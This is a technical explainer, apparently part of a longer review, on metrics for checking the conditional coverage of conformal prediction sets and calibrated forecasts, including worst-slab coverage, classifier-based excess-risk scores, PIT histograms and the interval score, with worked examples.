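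It isn't possible to try every direction, so the usual procedure draws some at random, 1,000 in the original experiments. For each direction, it sorts the cases by v·x and finds the lowest coverage in any sufficiently long run of consecutive cases. Suppose there are ten sorted cases and only the sixth and eighth are misses, so overall coverage is 80%. With δ = 0.3, a slab must contain at least three cases, and the worst slab, cases six to eight, has coverage of one third.

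This example also shows the problem with searching and scoring on the same data, since two misses can easily fall close together by chance. Even if true coverage is 90% everywhere, the lowest measured coverage over thousands of slabs is almost always below that. Braun and colleagues simulated perfect conditional coverage and found that the score fell further as the number of features grew. In their comparison of scores on synthetic data, 90% sets with perfect conditional coverage scored 0.79.

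The remedy is again to split the data. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) and *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) both use 25% of the test data for the search and 75% to measure coverage. If coverage is 90% everywhere, the coverage measured on the second sample averages 90%, regardless of the search result.

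But splitting can hide real failures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that the split version was often very close to the target and varied greatly with the directions drawn. If a quarter of 1,000 test cases are used for the search and δ = 0.1, the chosen slab may contain only 25 search cases. Observed coverage in a fixed slab of that size has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the search often picks a slab where coverage is low only by chance.

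Zhou and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the version that searches and scores on the same data. Its scores for constant-width 90% intervals on nine real data sets ranged from 0.44 to 0.74. Scores near 0.74 are weak evidence of failure, because perfect sets can score 0.79. The lowest score, 0.44 on medical spending data, is hard to attribute to chance, and scaling the intervals by an estimate of the local spread raised it to 0.80. Repeating the search on simulated hits and misses, as described earlier, is a better way to judge such scores because it shows how low they fall by chance.

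*TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, uses half the test data for the search. It tries one feature at a time and requires each slab to contain at least a fifth of the search cases. This reduces overfitting and makes the result easy to interpret, but it misses failures that depend on two features together. For example, if two features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and coverage is 80% when they have the same sign and 100% when they don't, every slab along either feature has 90% coverage. A diagonal slab containing the fifth of cases where the two features are closest to equal has 81% coverage.

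Oblique slabs can't isolate a failure in a small pocket of the input space. For example, suppose two features are evenly spread and coverage is 95% everywhere except in a central square, which contains a ninth of the cases and has coverage of 50%. Overall coverage is 90%, and no slab in any direction has coverage below 80%, because each one also includes many cases outside the square. With ten features and a central cube that contains the same share of cases, the failure is just as severe, but the worst slab has coverage of about 89%, only one point below overall coverage. Slabs are also poorly suited to categories, which have no natural order.

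Like the other minimum scores, worst-slab coverage ignores overcoverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) proposes a version that penalizes both overcoverage and undercoverage. Feldman and colleagues instead take the absolute difference between worst-slab and overall coverage, to stop methods from improving their score just by widening all their intervals. But sufficiently wide intervals bring both coverages to 100% and the difference to zero, so their claim that the difference stays fixed when every interval grows equally can't be true in general.

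The slab difference is still a useful check on the dependence scores, because reducing the dependence between coverage and length evidently doesn't always bring coverage closer to the target across the input space. Feldman and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty on the correlation between coverage and length. The correlation fell on all nine of their real data sets, but the slab difference improved on only seven. On ship propulsion data, the correlation fell by 75% while the slab difference grew by 58%. The average interval more than doubled in length, although overall coverage stayed near 90%.

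### Larger sets for harder inputs

Set-size adaptivity, the property that harder inputs get larger sets, needs its own checks. Angelopoulos and Bates begin with a histogram of set sizes. A large average suggests an imprecise model or a poor conformal score. A wide spread is generally a good sign, but it doesn't show that the hard inputs get the large sets. For example, the program that returns either the whole number line or an empty set at random has the widest possible spread, but its set sizes don't depend on difficulty.

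A histogram of set sizes is more informative than the average size alone. In the ImageNet experiment by Cauchois and colleagues, their method returned at most two classes for 80% of the images, but the 2% of sets that contained all 1,000 classes added 20 classes to the average size.

The next step is to compare size with difficulty. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) does this on ImageNet and finds smaller sets for easier images. A common measure of difficulty is the rank of the true class when the model's probabilities are sorted from highest to lowest. A rank of 1 means the model's top choice was right.

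Coverage checks should not group images by the rank of the true class, because that rank depends on the outcome. If a perfect model gives one class a probability of 90% and another 10%, the smallest set with 90% coverage contains only the first class. Coverage is then 100% among images with rank 1 and zero among those with rank 2, even though the sets are correct.

Sets can also be larger for harder cases and still have the wrong coverage. For example, two equally large groups might have correct predicted means and normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in the easy group and 4 in the hard group.

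| Group | Half-width given | Coverage | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.33 | 98% | 1.64 |
| Hard | 5.36 | 82% | 6.58 |

The hard group's intervals should be four times as wide, but they are only 2.3 times as wide. Overall coverage is still 90%, and a plot of size against difficulty looks right because the intervals widen with difficulty. The hard group's coverage depends on whether they widen enough, which the plot doesn't show.

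Neural networks can fail in the same way. Feldman and colleagues simulated a majority group with 80% of the cases and a noisier minority group with 20%, and trained a network to produce 90% intervals. The average interval length was 1.55 for the majority and 6.45 for the minority, but the intervals covered 80% of majority cases and only 68% of minority cases. If lengths had been constant within each group, the correlation between length and coverage would have been only −0.12, so a small correlation can accompany a difference of 12 percentage points in coverage.

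Sets of equal size can have perfect conditional coverage if all inputs are equally hard. Set-size adaptivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for conditional coverage, so a report on prediction sets should give results for each separately.

### Estimating difficulty by transforming the input

Ranks also make poor groups because most images share the same one. A classifier with 80% accuracy gives rank 1 to 80% of the images, so they can't be divided into bins of equal size and increasing difficulty. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, estimate difficulty from the input instead. They add a little random noise to an image several times and compare the model's outputs before and after. The ease of image x is

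E(x) = (1/K) Σ sim(f(x), f(t_k(x))),

where f gives the model's class probabilities, t_k(x) is the k-th of K noisy copies, and sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. If the output hardly changes, the image counts as easy.

They sort the images by ease, cut them into equal bins, usually 50, and compute two scores:

- T-CV is the largest absolute gap between a bin's coverage and the target.
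- T-SS compares the average set size in each bin with the average rank of the true class. It is the R² of a straight line through the bins (the share of the variation in size that the line explains), with a minus sign if the line slopes down.

T-CV checks coverage conditional on estimated ease, and T-SS checks set-size adaptivity. If we measure difficulty by the standard deviation of the errors in the two-group example, an equivalent of T-SS would be a perfect 1, but the coverage gap would be 0.08 in both groups.

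To test T-SS, Jang and Lee combined nine ImageNet classifiers with four conformal methods, giving 36 pairs. For each pair they ran 1,000 trials:

1. Draw 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set.
2. Compute T-SS and the competing scores on them.
3. Compare random subsets of 100 images, 10,000 times, and record how often the harder subset also has the larger average set.

They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the success rate in step 3 over the 1,000 trials. The correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 for T-SS, and was almost always between −0.2 and 0.2 for SSCV and a variant that uses each individual set size (ESCV). T-SS had the strongest correlation in 24 of the 36 pairs. Deficit, which counts how many more classes a set would need to include the true one, had the strongest in the other 12. Its correlations were negative, as they should be, and reached −0.87.

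The comparison favours T-SS, because step 3 also defines difficulty as the average rank of the true class. SSCV and ESCV measure coverage, while the experiment tested whether set size follows difficulty, so their weak correlations don't make them bad scores.

Both new scores assume that unstable outputs indicate hard images. Jang and Lee checked this on four classifiers and found that the average rank generally fell as ease rose. But a model can be stable and wrong. If it confidently mistakes every wolf for a husky, even with a little noise added, the wolves count as easy. They then share bins with many images that really are easy, which can hide the misses.

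T-SS also depends on the classifier. A very accurate classifier gives nearly every image rank 1, so difficulty hardly varies between bins. For one conformal method, T-SS was 0.93 with a 70%-accurate classifier and 0.63 with an 89%-accurate one. T-SS is therefore suitable only for comparing conformal methods on the same classifier.

Like any worst-bin score, T-CV needs a chance level for comparison. With 20,000 test images in 50 bins, perfect 90% sets would have a T-CV of about 0.04. Averaged over the nine classifiers, T-CV was 0.30 for the simple threshold recipe described at the start and about 0.05 for two methods by Jang and Lee, close to the value for perfect sets. However, both methods set a separate threshold for each range of ease, so T-CV tests them on the variable they were designed to handle.

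The most striking failure came from applying the simple recipe, with a target of 80%, to a classifier with 88% accuracy. Overall coverage was 79.9%. The average set contained 0.85 classes, so many sets must have been empty. T-SS was −0.71, so harder images tended to get smaller sets, and T-CV was 0.785, so coverage in the worst bin was about 1.5%. Yet SSCV was a nearly perfect 0.002, presumably because empty sets and single-class sets shared a size bin.

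## Training a classifier to find where coverage fails

The scores in the previous section detect only failures that fit their groups, slabs or size bins. Braun and colleagues use a more flexible method, labeling each test case 1 if its prediction set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, then training a classifier to predict this label from the inputs. If coverage is 90% at every input, the inputs don't help predict the label, so no classifier can do better on average than a constant forecast of 90%. A classifier that reliably does better on new cases has detected inputs where coverage differs from 90%.

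### Measuring the improvement

Let t be the target coverage, Z the label and p(x) the true coverage at input x. A proper scoring rule ℓ(q, Z) gives the penalty for forecasting a hit with probability q. The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is the expected penalty for always forecasting t, minus the expected penalty for forecasting the true coverage:

ERT = E[ℓ(t, Z)] − E[ℓ(p(X), Z)].

Under the Brier score, (q − Z)², the expected penalty for a forecast q at an input with coverage p is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the hits and is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when we subtract the expected penalty for forecasting p from that for forecasting t. The difference is (t − p)², and the ERT is its average over all inputs.

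In the earlier example, 90% intervals cover 98% of outcomes in one half of the cases and 82% in the other. Forecasting a coverage probability of 0.9 for every case gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting 0.98 in the first half and 0.82 in the second lowers the score to 0.0836. The ERT is the difference, 0.0064, which equals the square of the 0.08 gap between each half's coverage and the 0.9 target.

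Nobody knows p(x), so a trained classifier h takes its place:

ERT(h) = E[ℓ(t, Z)] − E[ℓ(h(X), Z)] ≤ ERT.

The inequality holds because p(x) has the lowest expected penalty at every input, so replacing it with h can only increase the amount subtracted. With the Brier score, the shortfall is the average of (h(X) − p(X))², so a poor classifier makes the failure look smaller on average. The bound holds in expectation, as Braun and colleagues say in their conference summary, so a single estimate can still exceed the true value by chance. The classifier must also be scored on cases it wasn't trained on.

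Zhou and colleagues use a more obvious score, the average distance between the classifier's predicted coverage and the target, but noise in the classifier inflates it. Suppose coverage equals the 90% target everywhere, but the classifier predicts 85% for half the inputs and 95% for the rest. The average distance is 0.05 when it should be 0. The ERT with the Brier score would be −0.0025 on average, because these predictions are worse than a constant 90%.

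### Absolute, squared and logarithmic versions

Braun and colleagues show that any convex measure of distance from the target has a matching scoring rule. Let f be a convex function that is zero at t and never negative, with slope f′ (taken as zero at t). The rule is

ℓ(q, Z) = −f(q) − (Z − q) f′(q).

At an input with coverage p, the expected penalty for forecasting q is −f(q) − (p − q) f′(q). This is the negative of the height at p of the tangent to f at q. Because f is convex, it never lies below its tangents, so the penalty is lowest when q = p, where it equals −f(p). When q = t, the tangent is flat at zero, so the penalty is zero. The two penalties differ by f(p), and the ERT is the average of f(p) over the inputs.

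The table gives the three standard versions, with their values for the example of 98% and 82% coverage.

| Version | What it averages over the inputs | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Absolute difference between p and t | 0.08 |
| L2 | (p − t)² | 0.0064 |
| Logarithmic | p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)) | 0.040 |

The L1 version is the easiest to interpret, since a value of 0.08 means that coverage differs from the target by 8 percentage points on average across inputs. The L2 version gives more weight to large gaps, and its square root is on the same scale as L1. The logarithmic version, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is especially sensitive to severe undercoverage. With a 90% target, an input where the prediction set always misses the outcome contributes 2.30 to the average, while one where it always covers the outcome contributes 0.105.

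The scoring rule for L1 depends only on whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below the target. The estimate therefore reduces to

L1-ERT = a(c_a − t) + b(t − c_b),

where a and b are the shares of held-out cases with predictions above and below the target, and c_a and c_b are the observed coverages in those two groups. This is the weighted coverage gap for two groups, but without the absolute values that create a noise floor.

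This is also why L1 is the easiest version to estimate. Suppose a classifier predicts 91% for the half with 98% coverage and 89% for the half with 82%. Both predictions are on the right side of the 90% target, so the L1 estimate equals the true value of 0.08. The L2 estimate is only 0.0015, less than a quarter of the true 0.0064.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they applied this construction to predicted event probabilities. They used real two-class models with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true calibration error. Their held-out estimate typically recovered 84% of the absolute error but only 37% of the squared error. Held-out estimates of the absolute error exceeded the true value in 13 to 34% of trials, depending on the method, while most methods fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials.

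### The cross-validated estimate

Cross-validation allows every test case to be used for both training and scoring:

1. Record the inputs of each test case and whether it was a hit or a miss.
2. Divide the cases at random into folds, usually five.
3. For each fold, train the classifier on the other four and predict the coverage of the cases left out.
4. For each case, take the penalty for forecasting t and subtract the penalty for the classifier's forecast.
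5. Average these differences over all cases.

Covmetrics, the method's Python package, uses five folds, the L1 version and LightGBM, a fast implementation of boosted decision trees.

ERT itself can't be negative, but its estimate can. If coverage equals the target everywhere, the L1 estimate averages zero whatever the classifier predicts, so roughly half of the estimates are negative. With 1,500 cases and a 90% target, their standard deviation is about 0.3/√1500 = 0.008. An L1 value above about 0.013 would then be evidence of a failure at the one-sided 5% level. (The folds are not quite independent, so repeating the whole procedure on simulated hits and misses gives a safer threshold.)

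The L2 and logarithmic estimates are negative on average for perfect sets, because any prediction other than t adds to the penalty. They can also be negative when coverage fails badly. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, Braun and colleagues obtained an L1 value of 0.165 for one conformal method but a logarithmic value of −0.26. If coverage really is 16.5 points from the target on average, the true logarithmic value must be at least 0.05. The classifier was probably far too confident, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

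Berta and colleagues replace a negative overall estimate with zero, since a calibration error can't be negative. This makes sense for a single report, but it makes the estimates average above zero even for perfect forecasts. It seems better to keep the negative values when comparing several methods or averaging over data sets.

### Separating overcoverage from undercoverage

The two terms in the L1 formula measure overcoverage and undercoverage. Braun and colleagues tested this split by measuring sets with 90% coverage at every input against a target of 80%. As expected, the overcoverage term was about 0.10 and the undercoverage term was about zero.

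For L1, however, the split adds no information beyond overall coverage, because the overcoverage part minus the undercoverage part always equals overall coverage minus the target. Conformal sets have overall coverage close to the target, so their two parts are nearly equal whatever the pattern of failures.

The split is more useful for the other two versions. Suppose the target is 90%, and coverage is 95% at nine tenths of inputs and 45% at the rest. The L1 parts for overcoverage and undercoverage are both 0.045, but the L2 parts are 0.002 and 0.020, because the undercoverage is concentrated in fewer inputs and is more severe there. To compute the overcoverage part, the checker replaces every prediction below the target with the target itself, and for the undercoverage part it does the same to every prediction above the target.

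Different versions of the metric can rank methods differently. Braun and colleagues compared two conformal methods on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The first method had a lower L1 value (0.007 against 0.041) but a higher logarithmic value (0.409 against 0.191). They attribute this to the first method's empty sets, which have zero coverage and so count heavily in the logarithmic version.

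This explanation doesn't account for the size of the difference. The undercoverage part of the first method's logarithmic value was estimated at 0.323. With a 90% target, an undercovered input contributes at most 2.56 times as much to the logarithmic value as to the L1 value, so if that estimate is accurate, the true L1 value is at least 0.126. At least one of the two estimates must be far from its true value, so the L1 ranking is weak evidence that the first method has better conditional coverage.

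### Which classifier to use

Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight regression data sets with about 5,700 to 54,000 cases each. They used 40% of each data set to train a model and 10% to calibrate intervals of constant width, which should fail wherever the size of the errors varies with the inputs. They then used the classifiers to look for failures in samples of different sizes from the remaining half.

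The true ERT is unknown on real data, but estimates don't exceed it on average, so a higher estimate indicates a better classifier. For each data set, the largest estimate from any classifier at any sample size counts as 100%. The table gives averages over data sets, sample sizes and ten runs, with running times per 1,000 cases.

| Classifier | L1 | L2 | Logarithmic | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
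| TabICL (pretrained neural network, on a GPU) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 59.2% | 16.0 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.3% | 49.0% | 54.1% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 68.9% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 35.1% | 4.4 |
| k-means groups | 33.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 0.2 |

The last row uses the observed coverage in each k-means group as the prediction, which is the approach behind the usual coverage gap. It recovers about half as much as LightGBM for L1 and less than a quarter as much for L2. Apart from k-means, the classifiers perform similarly for L1, so LightGBM is a sensible default because it is fast. Random forests do much worse on the other two versions, which require accurate probabilities.

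The percentages are relative to the largest estimate, which may be well below the true miscoverage. They also average over small samples, where every classifier detects less miscoverage. LightGBM's 68.9% therefore doesn't mean that it misses 31% of the true miscoverage, and the k-means groups' figure of less than 40% isn't a share of the "actual miscoverage", as the conference summary describes it.

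The data sets were all tables of numbers and categories. For images or text, Braun and colleagues suggest a classifier that does well on standard benchmarks for that kind of data, but they didn't test this advice as thoroughly.

### Comparing the scores on the same data

Braun and colleagues showed how the scores differ using a simulation with known coverage. They drew eight features uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The outcome was normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 + |x| + x², where x is the first feature, so the other seven were irrelevant. They built 90% intervals in two ways, standard conformal and perfect. The standard conformal intervals all had the same width, so their coverage was close to 100% when x was near zero but only about two thirds when x was near −1 or 1. The perfect intervals used the true quantiles and had 90% coverage everywhere.

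The table gives each score on 1,500 test cases. The last column is the value that perfect intervals would have with unlimited data.

| Score | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Coverage gap, k-means groups | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Weighted coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Feature-stratified coverage | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.90 |
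| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.90 |
| Size-stratified score | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0 |
| HSIC | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Correlation of length and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0 |

The true average gap for the constant-width intervals was 0.098, so L1-ERT recovered 93% of it. The L2 value of 0.009 is in squared units, and its square root, 0.095, agrees with L1.

The coverage gap hardly distinguished the two kinds of interval with either 1,500 or 5,000 cases. With 1,500 cases, k-means produced only about six groups, each with a wide range of values of the first feature, so overcoverage and undercoverage cancelled within each group. The three size-based scores did not detect the failure, as is always the case when the intervals are equally long. A score that groups cases by outcome indicated a failure for both kinds of interval, as expected from the problem with outcome groups described earlier.

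Even with 50,000 cases, worst-slab coverage was below 0.90 for the perfect intervals, which Braun and colleagues count as a failure of the score. But with 1,500 cases, the score was 0.05 lower for the constant-width intervals than for the perfect ones, a difference about three times the variation between repeated runs. Comparing the score with its simulated chance level instead of 0.90 would probably have been enough to tell the two apart.

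The simulation also suits boosted trees, which are good at picking out one relevant feature among several. Someone who suspected the first feature and divided it into ten bins would have found the failure without a classifier. ERT's advantage is that nobody has to guess which feature to examine. In a harder variant, the outcomes were three times as spread out in ten narrow strips of the first feature. With 3,000 test cases, LightGBM tracked the drops in coverage much better than the k-means groups did.

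### Locating the failure

The classifier's predictions can show which cases are affected, unlike a single number. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with hourly bicycle rentals. Constant-width intervals had nearly the right overall coverage, but plotting predicted coverage against the hour of the day revealed undercoverage during commuting hours, when rentals vary most. This suggested using intervals that widen where rentals vary more. Two such methods reduced the problem, and the one based on estimated quantiles gave the most even coverage over the day.

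Sorting the predicted coverages from lowest to highest and plotting them gives a curve, which is flat at the target for perfect sets. The area between the curve and the target measures undercoverage where the curve is below the target and overcoverage where it is above. These two areas make up the average-distance score, so they share its upward bias. A steep drop at the left end could reflect a badly covered subgroup or a few noisy predictions. Measuring the actual coverage of those cases on held-out data would show which.

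### What can go wrong

A weak classifier misses real coverage failures. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their score ranked nine interval methods correctly in four simulations. With their recommended combination of classifiers, the rank correlation with the true order was between 0.78 and 0.90. With logistic regression, the correlation fell sharply in the simulation where the outcome depended nonlinearly on the inputs. Without extra terms, logistic regression can only make predicted coverage rise or fall along a feature, so it can't represent coverage that is high in the middle and low at both ends. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least about 800 cases for ordinary regression problems.

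A value near zero doesn't prove conditional coverage. *Metrics for Conditional Conformal Prediction*, part of the documentation for the conformal prediction library MAPIE, describes such a value as little detectable improvement "given the chosen classifier and loss". In the earlier all-or-nothing example, where a random tenth of inputs have no coverage, the true L1-ERT is 0.18, but the expected estimate is zero with any classifier.

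ERT can also overlook a small group because it averages over all inputs. Suppose 2% of patients have 50% coverage and the rest have slightly more than 90%, so overall coverage is exactly 90%. Even a perfect classifier would give an L1-ERT of only 0.016, about two standard deviations above zero with 1,500 cases. Checking the 30 patients in that group directly would reveal about 15 misses instead of the three expected at 90% coverage. ERT is therefore useful alongside checks of named groups, but it can't replace them.

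Comparisons between forecasters need the same classifier, the same version of ERT and the same number of test cases. A better classifier or a larger sample detects more of the coverage failure, so a forecaster tested on 10,000 cases can look worse than an identical one tested on 1,000. Even under equal conditions, a forecaster whose failures depend on one feature may look worse than one whose equally large failures depend on a complicated combination of features.

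Braun and colleagues kept these conditions fixed when they compared 13 conformal methods on 12 data sets. Methods designed for conditional coverage generally had the lowest L1-ERT, but often produced larger prediction sets. On the bank8FM data set, constant-width intervals had an L1-ERT of 0.098. Scaling the intervals by an estimate of the local spread reduced this to 0.014 and made them about 12% wider on average.

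### Estimating the variance of conditional coverage

Colombo proposes the variance of conditional coverage across inputs as an alternative score. This variance is the same as L2-ERT when overall coverage equals the target. It can also be used in the Cantelli bound described earlier, which gives an upper limit on how many inputs have poor coverage.

Colombo estimates coverage at an input as the share of hits among its k nearest neighbours in a separate sample, then computes the variance of these estimates over the evaluation cases. Colombo sets k to the natural logarithm of the sample size, rounded down.

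The experiments used 95% prediction sets from four conformal methods on each of four data sets: US crime rates, airfoil noise, forest types and CIFAR-10 images (reduced to 80 features by a neural network). Half of each data set was used to train the model, and an eighth was used for each of calibration, finding neighbours, estimating the variance and testing. The estimated variances were between 0.007 and 0.015.

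Much of this is probably noise. If coverage is c at every input, the share of hits among k neighbours still has variance c(1 − c)/k. The crime data contain about 2,000 communities, so an eighth is about 250 and k is 5. The table compares Colombo's estimates with the variance expected from chance alone, given each method's average estimated coverage.

| Method, crime data | Average coverage | Estimated variance | Chance alone, k = 5 |
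|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Constant width | 0.963 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Scaled by local spread | 0.956 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Locally weighted | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the estimated variance and for the order of the methods. Quantile regression ranks best mainly because it has the highest overall coverage, which makes its hits less variable, so the results don't show that it has better conditional coverage. For the airfoil data, where k is also 5, the estimates are between 0.012 and 0.015, and chance accounts for about 0.010 of each.

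Colombo reports that the estimate stays stable even with fairly small samples. But k is 5 for every sample size from 149 to 403, so the noise would also stay about the same. Colombo's comparison with L1-ERT has a similar problem, because it computes L1-ERT from the same neighbour averages instead of by cross-validation. With five neighbours, this method would give an average gap of about 0.077 even for sets with perfect 95% coverage.

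Using more neighbours would reduce the noise but hide real differences, because the average would include less similar inputs. Subtracting the expected noise, as in the correction for squared gaps described earlier, would help more.

Neither change makes the Cantelli bound safe, because the bound can fail when the variance is underestimated. If coverage is 100% at a random 95% of inputs and zero at the rest, the true variance is 0.0475, but the estimate from five neighbours would be about 0.0095. The bound would then imply that at least 96% of inputs have coverage above 47%, when only 95% do.

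Colombo's theorem guards against this by replacing the estimated variance V with

V + 2e + e² + 3s,

where e is a limit on the error of the estimated coverage at every input, and s allows for the finite number of evaluation cases. Both allowances are large compared with the variances they correct. An average of five hits and misses can only be a multiple of 0.2, so where true coverage is 95%, the error is at least 0.05. That alone adds 0.10, more than twice the largest variance possible with 95% marginal coverage. For the allowance s to hold with 95% confidence, 3s must be about 0.30 with 188 evaluation cases, the number in the airfoil experiment. It falls below the largest possible variance only with more than about 7,400 cases.

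The experiments set both allowances to zero, so the plotted curves are estimates rather than guaranteed bounds. Colombo compares them with coverage on the test data, but that coverage also comes from neighbour averages. A simulation with known coverage, like the one Braun and colleagues used, would be a better test.

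## Checking full distributions, interval scores and forecasts made over time

Coverage scores record only whether each outcome fell inside an interval. When the forecast is a full distribution, the PIT shows where in that distribution each outcome fell, which gives a better idea of what went wrong.

### PIT histograms by group

A U-shaped PIT histogram means that too many outcomes land in the tails of their forecasts, usually because the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide. If the bars rise from left to right, the forecasts are too low, and if they fall, the forecasts are too high.

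A PIT histogram can be flat overall when it combines a U-shaped histogram from one group with a hump-shaped one from another. Suppose normal forecasts have the right means, but the reported standard deviations are 20% too small in group A and 30% too large in group B, and the groups are equally large. The table gives the share of PIT values in each bin of width 0.1 from 0 to 0.5. The bins above 0.5 are omitted because they mirror these.

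| PIT | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 15.3% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9.8% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 10.5% |

With 500 cases in each group, a chi-squared test on ten bars would detect the failure in either group almost every time. The same test on all 1,000 cases would reject the pooled histogram only about one time in ten.

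Splitting the data into two groups also helps to explain a U-shaped histogram, which can occur when forecasts have the right width but are shifted, as in Hamill's example. If the bars rise in one group and fall in the other, the problem is bias, and widening the forecasts would not fix it.

Small groups need fewer bars. With 200 cases and ten bars, each bar should hold 20 cases, but chance alone moves it between about 12 and 28. The groups must also come from the inputs or the forecasts. (For outcomes selected because they are extreme, the truncated PIT described earlier replaces the ordinary one.)

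### Auto-calibration and weaker notions

Gneiting and Resin arrange the notions of calibration for full distributions in a hierarchy. From strongest to weakest, the main ones are:

- Auto-calibration: among cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.
- Threshold and quantile calibration: the forecast is right about one feature of the distribution at a time. For example, among days given a 30% chance of staying below 20 °C, 30% do. Among days whose forecast has its 90% point at 25 °C, 90% of temperatures are at or below 25 °C.
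- Probabilistic and marginal calibration: the PIT is uniform over all cases (probabilistic), or the average of the forecast distributions matches the distribution of all outcomes (marginal).

Auto-calibration implies all the other notions of calibration. For continuous forecasts with the same range of possible outcomes, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent, and each implies the two weakest notions, neither of which implies the other.

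Forecasts can satisfy the two weakest notions of calibration without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin prove this with three equally common forecasts for three ordered outcomes, such as a dry, normal or wet season.

| Forecast: dry, normal, wet | What happened: dry, normal, wet |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

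The average forecast gives each kind of season a probability of one third, which matches how often each occurs. The PIT, with the usual random draw for discrete outcomes, is uniform over all cases. But among seasons given a 50% chance of being normal, only 10% of PIT values fall in the lowest quarter, while 40% fall in each of the two middle quarters. The PIT values from the other two forecasts offset this hump when all cases are combined.

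Reliability diagrams for "dry" and "wet" would also look perfect. The failure appears only in the diagram for "normal", where 25% forecasts come true 10% of the time and 50% forecasts come true 80%.

Forecasts can satisfy both threshold and quantile calibration without being auto-calibrated. Resin and colleagues construct six forecasts that satisfy both, although one gives the three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% when the true probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. This cannot happen with yes-or-no events, because a flat PIT histogram then guarantees auto-calibration.

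Auto-calibration is very hard to check for numerical outcomes. A model with continuous inputs rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice, so there is usually only one outcome to compare with each forecast. The middle notions are easier to check, but they require a separate reliability diagram for every threshold or quantile of interest.

Checking auto-calibration also can't reveal that a forecast ignores useful information. If a forecaster always issues the same interval, taken from the overall distribution of outcomes, the check groups all cases together and tests only overall coverage. The interval passes whatever features it ignores. The climatological forecaster in the earlier weather example, who ignores the atmospheric state μ, is auto-calibrated for the same reason.

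### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, does penalize an uninformative interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just the length u − l if y is inside. Lower scores are better. A 90% interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 23, the interval misses by 3 and scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70.

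The factor 2/α gives the correct interval the best expected score. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval slightly always adds that amount to the length, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the interval. This lowers the expected score as long as more than 5% of outcomes lie above. The same holds for the lower end, so the expected score is lowest when 5% of outcomes fall on each side. An interval with all its misses on one side can have exactly 90% coverage and still have a worse expected score than one with 5% on each side.

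A single average score doesn't show whether a forecaster was miscalibrated or just had little information. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*, split it into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Computing uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration takes three sets of intervals: the original forecasts, recalibrated versions of them, and one constant interval between the 5% and 95% points of all outcomes. Uncertainty is the average score of the constant interval, so it is the same for every forecaster. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated intervals score than the constant one. Miscalibration is how much worse the original intervals score than the recalibrated ones.

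In the weather example with unlimited data, the climatological interval has an expected score of 5.83 and the ideal forecaster's interval has 4.13. Both have zero miscalibration, but discrimination is 0 for the climatological interval and 1.71 for the ideal one. The decomposition therefore shows that the climatological interval, which is constant, is calibrated but uninformative.

### Isotonic calibration

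Recalibration is the difficult step in measuring auto-calibration, because it requires replacing each interval's ends with the true 5% and 95% points of the outcomes that follow that exact interval. If every interval occurs only once, those points can't be estimated from the data.

Allen and colleagues solve this by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. One interval counts as higher than another if neither of its ends is lower. Isotonic distributional regression then finds the best-scoring recalibrated intervals that keep this order. If outcomes for some slightly higher intervals turn out lower than expected, the method pools those intervals with their neighbours, so each estimate uses many cases. Forecasts are isotonically calibrated if no order-preserving recalibration would improve their expected score.

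Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration. The two are equivalent if the true 5% and 95% quantiles never fall when the ends of the forecast interval rise. This is a natural property of informative forecasts. Without it, isotonic miscalibration can be smaller than the auto-calibration error.

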